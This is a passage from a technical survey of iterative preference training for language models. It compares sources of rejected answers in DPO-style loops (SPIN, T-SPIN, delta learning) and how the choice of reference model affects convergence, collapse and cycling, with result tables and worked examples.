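| Method | Rounds | DPO runs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
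|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| Old rejected answers only | 2 | 2 | 19.69 | 20.96 | 10.2 |
| Old rejected answers only | 4 | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
| Old rejected answers and temporary model | 2 | 4 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the old rejected answers. With four DPO runs either way, using the temporary model adds only 0.4 points to the win rate and 2.2 to the length-controlled win rate, which is about the sampling error of the difference. But it reaches that level with half as many prompts.

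The old answers also enlarge the pool from which the method picks the worst, so some of the gain might come from sampling more. In the first round, Mt is M0, so the "old" answers are seven extra samples from the same model. After that round, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4, against 13.3 for ordinary self-rewarding. The lead grew to between four and seven points in later rounds, when M0 was older than Mt. This suggests that the age of the answers matters, but a control with 14 answers from Mt in every round would give stronger evidence.

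Wang and colleagues describe the computation as equal, but they count only DPO runs. If ordinary self-rewarding also used seven answers per prompt, the full method generated and scored 1.5 times as many answers, and the version with only old rejected answers generated and scored twice as many.

Answer length also complicates the result. The average answer grew from 1,324 characters to 1,882 under ordinary self-rewarding and to 2,063 under the full method. Adjusting for length cuts the full method's lead from 9.8 points to 8.0, and cuts the lead of the version with only old rejected answers from 9.4 to 5.8. Wang and colleagues don't report answer lengths for that version, but the size of the adjustment suggests that its answers were long too.

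The benefit varies a good deal between models. Each cell gives the score for ordinary self-rewarding, then for the full temporal method.

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.4 → 8.2 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7 → 29.4 | 19.9 → 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 32.9 → 33.7 | 35.6 → 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 → 35.9 | 21.5 → 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 → 35.2 | 25.5 → 30.6 |

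The 3B model's gain disappears after adjusting for length. The temporal method made little difference on tests with known answers. The 8B model scored 56.3 on GSM8K with the method and 55.0 without it, and solved about four more of the 164 HumanEval coding problems with it.

### Old answers remove the stopping point

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that helps to compare sources of rejected answers. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If the two halves of each pair are independent draws, the exact minimum of the DPO loss is

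$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SPIN's ideal update uses demonstrations as the chosen answers and Mt as both the reference and the source of rejected answers. It stops changing the model once the model matches the demonstrations. If M0 generates the rejected answers instead, the ratio between the chosen and rejected answer distributions, π_w/π_l, stays fixed, so every round pushes the model equally hard in the same direction.

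The table shows how often the model gives answer A after each round in the two-answer example from the section on demonstrations. The target is 80% for A, β = 2, and Mt is the reference throughout.

| Source of rejected answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 50% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| M0 | 50% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 94.1% |
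| Three quarters latest, one quarter M0 | 50% | 66.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 83.5% |

When M0 supplies the rejected answers, the model passes its target in the third round and continues past it. The replay mixture eventually settles at 90%. If M0 supplied more than 40% of the rejected answers, the model would eventually give A every time.

Overshooting is a fault when the aim is to match demonstrations. In a loop with a judge there is no fixed target, and continuing in the same direction is useful as long as the direction is right. But suppose the judge adds no information, so that the chosen answers are merely typical of Mt. The formula then gives

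$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The pairs now amplify whatever has changed since M0. If earlier rounds made the answers more accurate and also longer, the next round trains for more of both. This may partly explain why the temporal method's answers got longer so quickly.

There is little evidence on the effect of replay. In SPIN's later rounds, half the training pairs came from the round before, but Chen and colleagues' scores don't isolate the effect of those older pairs. The SPACE paper, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, describes a method by Alami and colleagues that steadies SPIN by drawing rejected answers from a geometric mixture of past checkpoints. The theory of such mixtures depends on the choice of reference model. Including a modest share of older answers is easier to justify than switching completely to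 M0, because it keeps the latest answers in the training data, where they still correct an overshoot.

### T-SPIN: three answers instead of two

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the latest checkpoint's answer and add M0's as a third. Their method, T-SPIN, trains the model to prefer the demonstration y to Mt's answer y′, and y′ to M0's answer y₀:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\beta\log\pi(y \mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y' \mid x)\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\beta\log\pi(y' \mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

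Here ℓ is the logistic loss from SPIN, β (α in the paper) scales the differences, and γ (β in the paper) is the weight of the M0 term. The experiments use β = 1 and γ = 0.1, except in the first round, when y′ and y₀ both come from M0 and γ = 0. The first term pushes the probability of y′ down and the second pushes it up a little, so only M0's answer is always treated as rejected. M0 needs to answer each prompt only once, before the first round.

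The loss also contains no reference model, because T-SPIN replaces SPIN's penalty for moving away from Mt with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. This changes the best score function from β log(π/π_t) to β log π.

Wang, Sun and colleagues trained on 50,000 UltraChat examples for five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. The table gives the average score on ten tests for Zephyr-7B, which started at 38.56.

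| Method | Reference | M0 term | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Mt | no | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the M0 term | none | no | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | none | yes | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

T-SPIN also beat SPIN on Mistral-7B, where its score rose from 42.51 to 45.02 while SPIN's ended at 42.32. On Zephyr, nearly nine tenths of the gain came from two tests, GSM8K (25.9 to 40.7) and IFEval (2.8 to 31.1). An IFEval score of 2.8 means M0 hardly followed instructions. In one published example, M0 responds to a request for a thank-you card with a list of ten questions about the organisation. Answers like that are easy to improve on, so the experiment is weak evidence about old answers from a competent starting model.

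T-SPIN adds an M0 term to SPIN and removes the reference model. The runs in the last two rows of the table both lack a reference model, so the 1.7-point difference between them after five rounds reflects the M0 term. Another variant tests the effect of removing the reference model by keeping all three answers and restoring Mt as the reference. It scored below full T-SPIN in every round.

Even so, the M0 term may be repairing damage that the missing reference causes. Without the term or a reference, the exact minimum of the loss would be

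$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. At β = 1, the model in the two-answer example would jump from 50% to 80%, then fall back to 50% in the next round. It would not stay at 80% even after matching the demonstrations, whereas SPIN would. The M0 term opposes the backward swing, because it favours whatever Mt does more often than M0. Real training stops well short of the minimum, but the version without the term did lose six points on GSM8K in its second round before recovering. To find out whether old answers help an ordinary loss with a reference, the three-answer variant with a reference would have to be compared with SPIN. Wang, Sun and colleagues discuss it only in relation to full T-SPIN.

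### The cost of pushing down unlikely answers

A drawback of old answers is that the model may already avoid them. The DPO weight w doesn't account for this when the reference is Mt, because it starts each round at 0.5 no matter how unlikely the rejected answer has become. Training can therefore keep correcting an error that the model stopped making two rounds ago. In the toy example, pairing the later chosen answer (8, 5) with the early rejected one (2, 0) makes the gradient larger than it has ever been, but mostly rewards steps and examples that every current answer already includes.

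Training a model to lower the probability of text that is already unlikely can also change the probabilities of other answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A gradient step against a rejected token lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely token gains the most, and the rest can lose probability even though the training pair didn't involve them.

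The table shows one deliberately large step on a choice between four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of the unlikely token D also lowers B and C, and raises A, which the model would often write. If the chosen answer began with C, this step would make that answer less likely. Lowering A instead raises all the alternatives. This is an argument for using rejected answers that the current model is likely to produce.

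Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using pairs written by other models or people. During DPO, the log-probability of every kind of answer they tracked fell, including the chosen answers and their paraphrases. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's own top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. As a counterintuitive fix, they fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

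These were small models, trained for many epochs on other writers' text, so the effect in a short round could be much weaker. M0's answers are also closer to Mt's own than another model's would be, because Mt descends from M0 and a few rounds at a low learning rate don't move it far. However, fresh answers don't avoid the problem completely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that DPO itself makes the rejected answers less likely as training proceeds, which strengthens the squeezing late in a run. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem with "easy negatives" in models that process images as well as text, where the DPO weight often fails to shrink the rejected answer's gradient enough, even after the loss on the pair has become small.

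Training against rejected answers is still useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO gradient that raises the probability of chosen answers from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The first part accounts for most of the change on familiar data. The second has no clear effect there, but later in training it shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. Developers can also keep their rejected answers and change the optimiser, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* proposes.

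### A separate, weaker model

A smaller model can supply the rejected answers without a judge, since its answers are assumed to be worse than a larger model's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own.

A simple experiment counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. The model had learned to add headings and went far beyond the number in the chosen answers. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1. Rejected answers from an old checkpoint carry the same risk if they differ from newer answers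 in something like length.

The experiment closest to an iterative loop used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and a 3B Llama model's as the rejected ones. Like M0's answers, the 3B model's contain many mistakes that the stronger model doesn't make. Training on these pairs raised the average over eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3, and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. Fine-tuning on the 8B model's own answers alone lowered it to 62.7, so the contrast with the weaker answers did help, though the gain was small.

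Gains were much larger when neither answer came from the model in training. Geng and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. Training it to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B version raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which rely on much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based ranking on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs.

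A further experiment covered all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model being trained worse, and both took chosen answers from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. This is probably because those rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

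Pan and colleagues reach a partly different conclusion. When they fixed the chosen answers and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little, but better chosen answers improved it consistently. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen answers stop helping much once they match the model's own level. In both papers, making the rejected answers worse beyond a certain gap gains nothing. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they reran SPIN, which always uses the demonstration as the chosen answer. Using the worst of several answers as the rejected one raised the length-controlled win rate after four rounds only slightly, from 8.9 for ordinary SPIN to 9.8.

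### Own answers or other models' answers

In 2024, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* compared a range of training methods and found that sampling from the current model and lowering the probability of bad answers both generally helped. Later work has found exceptions. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either fixed preference pairs from other models or pairs from the model being trained. PairRM ranked the answers in both cases. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

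| Pairs in round 1, then round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr-7B SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed (after round 1) | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own (after round 1) | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, did better with its own answers from the start. Zephyr did better with its own answers only after a round of training on other models' answers. Phi-2's scores are too low and too close together to support a firm conclusion. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied answers early in training, to learn what the judge prefers, and good answers later. But their experiment changes the chosen and rejected answers together, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

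*AIR* (2025) compares ways of mixing a model's own answers with answers from other models. The best results came from pairing one answer from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with each of four answers from other models. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.4 points on average, and pairs from the checkpoint alone by 2.6. Either answer in a pair could be the rejected one. The distribution of score gaps was the same for every mixture, so a wider gap can't explain the advantage. The result suggests that training works better when a pair contrasts the model's current behaviour with something it would not have written.

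### What to measure before training

The latest checkpoint is a sensible default. Before switching, a developer can take about 400 prompts, keep the chosen answers fixed, and collect rejected answers from each candidate source. Four measurements on these pairs are cheap compared with a training round:

- **Score gap.** A held-out judge scores both answers without knowing who wrote them. A gap well below half a point on a five-point scale is a warning, although that threshold comes from one set of experiments with one starting model and GPT-4o as the judge.
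- **Correct order.** The labelling check described for self-judging shows how often the chosen answer really is the better one. A source that produces a wide gap on average can still have many pairs the wrong way round.
- **Likelihood under Mt.** The average log-probability per token shows how far the rejected answers are from what Mt writes. The share of tokens below, say, 1% is also useful, because squeezing happens at individual tokens and an average can hide them.
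- **Shallow differences.** If length and formatting alone are enough to tell most chosen answers from rejected ones, the model can lower the loss by changing those and nothing else.

If the latest checkpoint's pairs have a large enough gap and are mostly in the right order, there is no reason to change the source. If the order is right but the gap has become small, sampling more answers per prompt is the simplest thing to try, since the worst of 14 is usually worse than the worst of seven. The next option is to add answers from older checkpoints. One way to do this is the temporal method's rule of using M0's answer only where it scores lowest. A developer can also cap the share of pairs that use older answers, or take them from a more recent checkpoint than M0.

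If the order is close to random, the developer should examine the judge first. Taking the rejected answers from M0 or a weaker model would improve the order, because those answers are worse on average, but the pairs would then teach the model how it differs from that source. This is useful only if the developer wants to enlarge the remaining differences.

These measurements can rule out a source, but they can't predict how much a model will learn from it. If two sources both look acceptable, a direct way to compare them is to train briefly on each, with the same prompts, chosen answers and number of steps, and then score the resulting models with the held-out judge. The better source may change from one round to the next, as it did for Zephyr, so the comparison is worth repeating when the score gap shrinks or progress slows.

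## Choosing the reference model and the size of each step

The DPO loss measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, so the choice of reference determines which model the penalty keeps the policy close to. The reference can stay at M0, move to Mt at the start of each round, or be a blend of the two. SPIN and SPPO move it every round, while *RLHF Workflow* keeps M0 throughout.

### How distance adds up

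Suppose the judge's preferences come from a fixed reward r, and each round reaches the exact minimum of its loss. With M0 as the permanent reference, every round then has the same solution, π₀·exp(r/β), where π₀ is M0's distribution over answers. Further rounds can only bring the model closer to it. If Mt becomes the reference instead, each round multiplies the last result by another factor of exp(r/β). After T rounds the policy is

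$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round at penalty β/T would give. Four rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.025, and a developer who wanted them to go no further than one round at 0.1 would have to set β to 0.4. The penalty limits each step but not the total distance.

The reference also affects how strongly each pair influences the update. If Mt is both the reference and the starting point, every pair starts with a DPO weight of 0.5. If M0 is the reference instead, and earlier rounds have already widened the log-probability gap on a similar pair by 20, the implied margin at β = 0.1 is 2 and the weight starts at 0.12. A fixed reference therefore shrinks the gradient from pairs that reinforce a change the model has already made, and updating the reference to Mt returns their starting weight to 0.5.

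### A model of the loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2026; not the group that introduced SPIN) studied what happens when such a loop runs for many rounds in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Most of their analysis uses IPO, the DPO variant with a fixed target gap, because its exact solution is simple. They consider one prompt with a limited list of possible answers, and assume a known probability that a judge prefers any one answer to any other.

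Three settings control the loop. The refresh share α says how much of the reference comes from the latest model, from 0 (always M0) to 1 (always Mt). The on-policy share λ is the fraction of compared answers that come from Mt, with the rest coming from a fixed source, here M0. The update strength is 1/β. (The paper uses the symbol β for this inverse.) One round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{P(y \succ \mu_t)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

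where P(y ≻ μ_t) is the answer's average win rate against the sampled answers. With α and λ both at 1, this is SPPO's ideal update.

In this example, the judge prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time. A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's whatever the mix of samples, so λ has no effect here. At β = 0.2, each round adds 0.2/0.2 = 1 to the reference model's log-odds of A. The table gives the probability of A, starting from 50%.

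| Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (α = 0) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Half refresh (α = 0.5) | 73.1% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| Mt (α = 1) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 100% |

The log-odds settle at 1/(1 − α), so a blend has the same limit as a fixed reference with the penalty reduced to β(1 − α). A blend with a high refresh share therefore restrains the model much less than it seems to. At α = 0.9, the effective penalty is a tenth of β, and the probability of A approaches 99.995%.

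The same example shows why the KL divergence between successive checkpoints is a poor measure of safety. With full refresh, it falls from 0.11 in the first round to 0.005 in the fifth, which looks like convergence, even though every round moves the log-odds by the same amount.

DPO takes larger steps than IPO at the same β. Its exact solution would fit the judge's log-odds, log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, whereas IPO uses the win-rate difference of 0.2. Dividing the log-odds by β = 0.2 gives 4.2, which takes A from 50% to 98.6% in one round, even with M0 as the reference. Real runs stop well short of the exact solution, so the model is more useful for predicting the direction of each setting's effect than the score after three rounds.

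### Collapse onto one answer

With full refresh, the two-answer model ends up always giving A. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of answers, so the policy's entropy falls to zero, if the preferences are strongly transitive. This means that the answers fit a single ranking and that an answer beats a distant rival at least as often as it beats one in between. The proof also requires neighbouring answers in the ranking to differ in at least one comparison. A refresh share below 1 keeps some of the spread, but the top answer's probability can still get arbitrarily close to 100% if 1/β is large enough or α is close enough to 1.

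Collapse onto a single answer is harmless when it is the only correct answer to a mathematics problem, but when the request is for a poem, it removes useful variety. If the judge ranks a bad answer first, the loop converges on that answer. The theorem describes the limit of many exact rounds, so it doesn't predict how much diversity a model will lose in three or four real rounds.

The on-policy share, sampled from the latest model, can also correct a ranking that depended on comparisons with weak answers. Suppose the judge prefers A to both B and C 60% of the time, and prefers B to C 90% of the time. If 80% of the sampled answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A's average win rate is 0.59 and B's is 0.81, so training favours B even though the judge prefers A to B. A fixed source of samples preserves this mistake. With on-policy sampling, C becomes rare as the model improves,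 comparisons between A and B start to dominate, and A's average win rate overtakes B's.

### Going round in circles

On-policy sampling causes trouble when preferences are circular. In the rock–paper–scissors case, each of three answers beats one of the others with probability 1/2 + a and loses to the third with the same probability. If the model gives all three equally often, nothing changes. But a small lead for one answer makes the answer that beats it more successful in the next round, and then the answer that beats that one. Chen, He and colleagues show that the model circles this balance point without settling if

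$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

For example, suppose preferences split 70/30, so that a = 0.2, with β = 0.2 and only on-policy answers (λ = 1). The second term is then 0.33. With half refresh (α = 0.5), the total is 0.58, and a small disturbance dies out. At α = 0.9, the total is 1.14, and the model keeps cycling. Halving the on-policy share at this α cuts the second term to 0.08 and the total to 0.89, so the disturbance dies out again. With full refresh (α = 1), the first term is already 1, so the total exceeds 1 for every β as long as λ is above zero.

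For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large because DPO's steps are four times as long when the preference is nearly even. In the same example, that term alone is 5.3, so the loop cycles even with M0 as a permanent reference. The feedback persists because Mt still generates the answers that the judge compares. At full on-policy sampling, β would have to exceed 0.46 to prevent this cycling.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any start, for IPO and any pattern of preferences:

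$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1$$

The double bars denote the spectral norm, a measure of a matrix's size. Here it measures how far the table of preferences departs from 50/50. In the rock–paper–scissors example the norm is 0.35, so with λ = 1 the guarantee holds only for α below 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.82, small disturbances die out, but the theorem does not cover large ones.

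The condition sensibly calls for a larger penalty, fewer on-policy answers and more of M0, but nobody could use it to set β for a language model, because the norm tends to grow with the number of possible answers and a language model has an enormous number of them. The DPO version is even stricter. With just three answers that M0 gives equally often and half of the samples on-policy, it requires a β above 72.

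### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen, He and colleagues tested whether these effects depend on tidy examples by building preference tables from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles; they dropped the rest. They then applied the update formula to each table 3,000 times. They simulated only a distribution over four answers and did not train a language model.

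On the cyclic tables, IPO oscillated more on average as either α or λ/β rose. On the transitive tables, the same changes drove the final entropy towards zero. Replacing the exact preference probabilities with estimates from five comparisons per pair did not change the general behaviour in the tables tested.

Two results complicate the advice. First, α made little difference to oscillation in the DPO simulations, which depended mainly on β and λ. This is consistent with the larger second term in the DPO condition and suggests that anchoring to M0 does little to reduce cycling under DPO. Second, the paper lists heavy on-policy sampling as a cause of collapse, but a larger λ slightly raised the average final entropy on the transitive tables for both losses.

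The simulations can't show how often real loops cycle, because their cycles arose from a judge that could compare one pair on verbosity and the next on correctness. A judge who applies one standard throughout would produce fewer cycles. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't produce any, as long as its scores stay fixed. Cycles are a more realistic worry with a pairwise judge, or with several annotators who want different things.

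### The argument that iterative DPO converges

Li and colleagues, whose work on SPIN appeared earlier, reach a more reassuring conclusion about iterative DPO with a refreshed reference. They prove that each round brings the model closer to an optimal policy π*:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) - \text{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The proof assumes that all preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with a single fixed reward, and that every round finds the exact optimum. The first assumption rules out cycles. It also removes the feedback through sampling, because under Bradley–Terry preferences the exact DPO solution doesn't depend on which answers the judge compares, as long as every answer has some chance of being sampled.

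The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "optimal". The proof requires π* to have an average reward at least as high as that of any model in the loop. Because the loop keeps concentrating probability on the highest-reward answer, π* must be the policy that always gives that answer, so converging to π* is the same as entropy collapse.

The paper's text, however, defines π* as proportional to exp(r), which keeps some probability on every answer, and the claim fails for that policy. With 70/30 preferences, π* would give A 70% of the time. Starting from an even split at β = 2, refreshed DPO gives A 60.4% of the time after one round, exactly 70% after two and 78.1% after three, so it moves past the supposed optimum. SPIN also refreshes its reference, but it stops changing the model once the model matches the demonstrations.

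### Moving the reference on fixed data

Experiments on trained models seem more favourable to a moving reference than the theory is. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during a single training run on fixed preference pairs. In the "hard" version, they copied the policy into the reference at regular intervals. In the "soft" version, they moved the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's after every step.

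They wanted to counter the weakness of DPO described earlier, that chosen answers can become less likely along with rejected ones. Once the margin on a pair is wide, the loss is nearly flat, and they argue that this makes the drop hard to reverse. Resetting the reference brings the pair's weight in the gradient back to 0.5. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences that were neither chosen nor rejected in any pair, while both of their versions lowered it.

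The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The base model trained on other models' answers, and the instruct model on its own.

| Reference | Base, length-controlled win rate | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, length-controlled win rate | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Fixed (ordinary DPO) | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| Soft update | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
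| Hard update, every 32 steps | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The gains on the base model are large, but the fixed-reference scores come from another group's paper that used the same setup, so part of the difference could come from training details. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained both versions themselves, on Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, the results were less one-sided. GPT-4 preferred the moving-reference outputs to those from ordinary DPO in eight of twelve comparisons, several of them close.

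The 2.8B models with a moving reference moved further from the starting model than those with a fixed reference, but at the same KL divergence they scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Lowering β with a fixed reference didn't produce the same result. The equivalence between T refreshed rounds and one round at β/T therefore doesn't hold in real training, where the result depends on the path the model takes as well as how far it moves.

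The soft update differs from the blend in the model of the loop, although both use the symbol α. The blend always contains a share of M0. In the soft update at α = 0.8, each step reduces M0's share of the reference to a fifth of its previous value, so the share is negligible after ten steps. The reference trails the policy by less than a step, margins never build up, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves from M0.

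Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, split a fixed dataset into two parts and changed the reference model once, between them. They first trained SOLAR 10.7B on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, then used the result as both the reference and the starting point for training on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The average over four tests was 74.3, compared with 72.7 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. More than two thirds of the gain came from TruthfulQA, and the MMLU score fell slightly.

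They explain the gain by saying that a better reference sets a higher bar for the policy. But when they split the same data at random instead of putting the easier set first, the average was 72.6, no better than ordinary DPO. The gain seems to have come from the order of the data, and changing the reference by itself had no measurable effect.

Kim and colleagues also found a reason to be careful about reusing pairs in a loop. On the UltraFeedback pairs, the average log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one was −39 under the SFT model and −25 after the first stage. It rose to +84 after the second stage, which trained the model on those pairs. Using that model as the reference for the same pairs would train the next policy to widen a gap that is already extreme.

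### Moving the reference in a loop

In online DPO, where the model writes new answers during training, a better reference isn't necessarily more useful. *BPO* (2024) compares a reference that follows the model writing the answers with a fixed reference that was already much better than the SFT model. The moving reference gave clearly better results on both tasks, so its advantage must come from keeping the policy near the model that wrote the answers, not from the quality of the reference.

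A moving reference can also carry mistakes forward. Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026) ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B, using a reward model to rank the model's answers and deliberately reversing some of the preference pairs. They compared two kinds of reference, one replaced every round and the other made by averaging the weights of all the checkpoints so far. They learned each checkpoint's share of the average from preference data, with a term that discouraged relying on a single checkpoint. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

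| Reference | Reversed pairs | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round | none | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Averaged | none | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Replaced each round | 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Averaged | 10% | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Replaced each round | 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Averaged | 30% | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

With clean labels, replacing the reference kept improving the model for all three rounds. With 10% of pairs reversed, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round. That is about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1, which is harder to attribute to chance. Averaging did better with both clean and partly reversed labels. An average with equal weights reached 63.7 with 10% of pairs reversed, so much of the benefit depended on the learned weights.

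This is decent evidence that blending works better than full replacement, at least for a small model with noisy labels. Fu and Xue didn't compare blending with keeping M0, so we can't tell from this which of those is better.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

The convergence theorem behind SPPO covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers want to deploy the last policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, MPO, whose final model should converge. MPO uses the same game as SPPO, with a pairwise judge.

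MPO has two KL penalties. One holds the policy to its own previous version and limits each update. The other pulls it towards a "magnet", a reference that stays fixed for many updates. If s is the strength of the pull and η the step size, the exact update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{magnet}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{P(y \succ \pi_k)/\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+s\eta}, \quad \beta = s + \frac1\eta$$

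This is the partial refresh in Chen, He and colleagues' model, with the magnet replacing M0. Because the refresh share is below 1, the loop can settle if the steps are small enough. The remaining distance then shrinks by at least the factor α with every update.

The pull toward the magnet changes the game, so the loop converges to an equilibrium slightly different from the one the judge's preferences define. MPO therefore moves the magnet to the current policy from time to time and runs the loop again. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that these successive equilibria approach the equilibrium of the original game.

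The version used in the experiments is simpler than the one analysed, and the convergence proof doesn't cover it. To save memory, it also freezes the opponent between magnet updates, so the policy trains against the magnet's answers instead of its own latest ones. If each stretch of training ran to its optimum, it would amount to one round with full refresh and fully on-policy answers, the setting that always cycles in rock–paper–scissors.

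Three rounds of self-play safety training, using a policy-gradient loss instead of DPO, improved Gemma 2B. A separate cost model, which gives safer answers lower scores, rated its answers to one set of prompts at 6.4 before training and at −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after the three rounds. According to GPT-4o, the final model beat the SFT model on 79.5% of prompts and lost on 9.6%. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play beat the SFT model on only 30.1% and tied on more than half. Keeping the reference fixed for the whole run also did worse than updating it.

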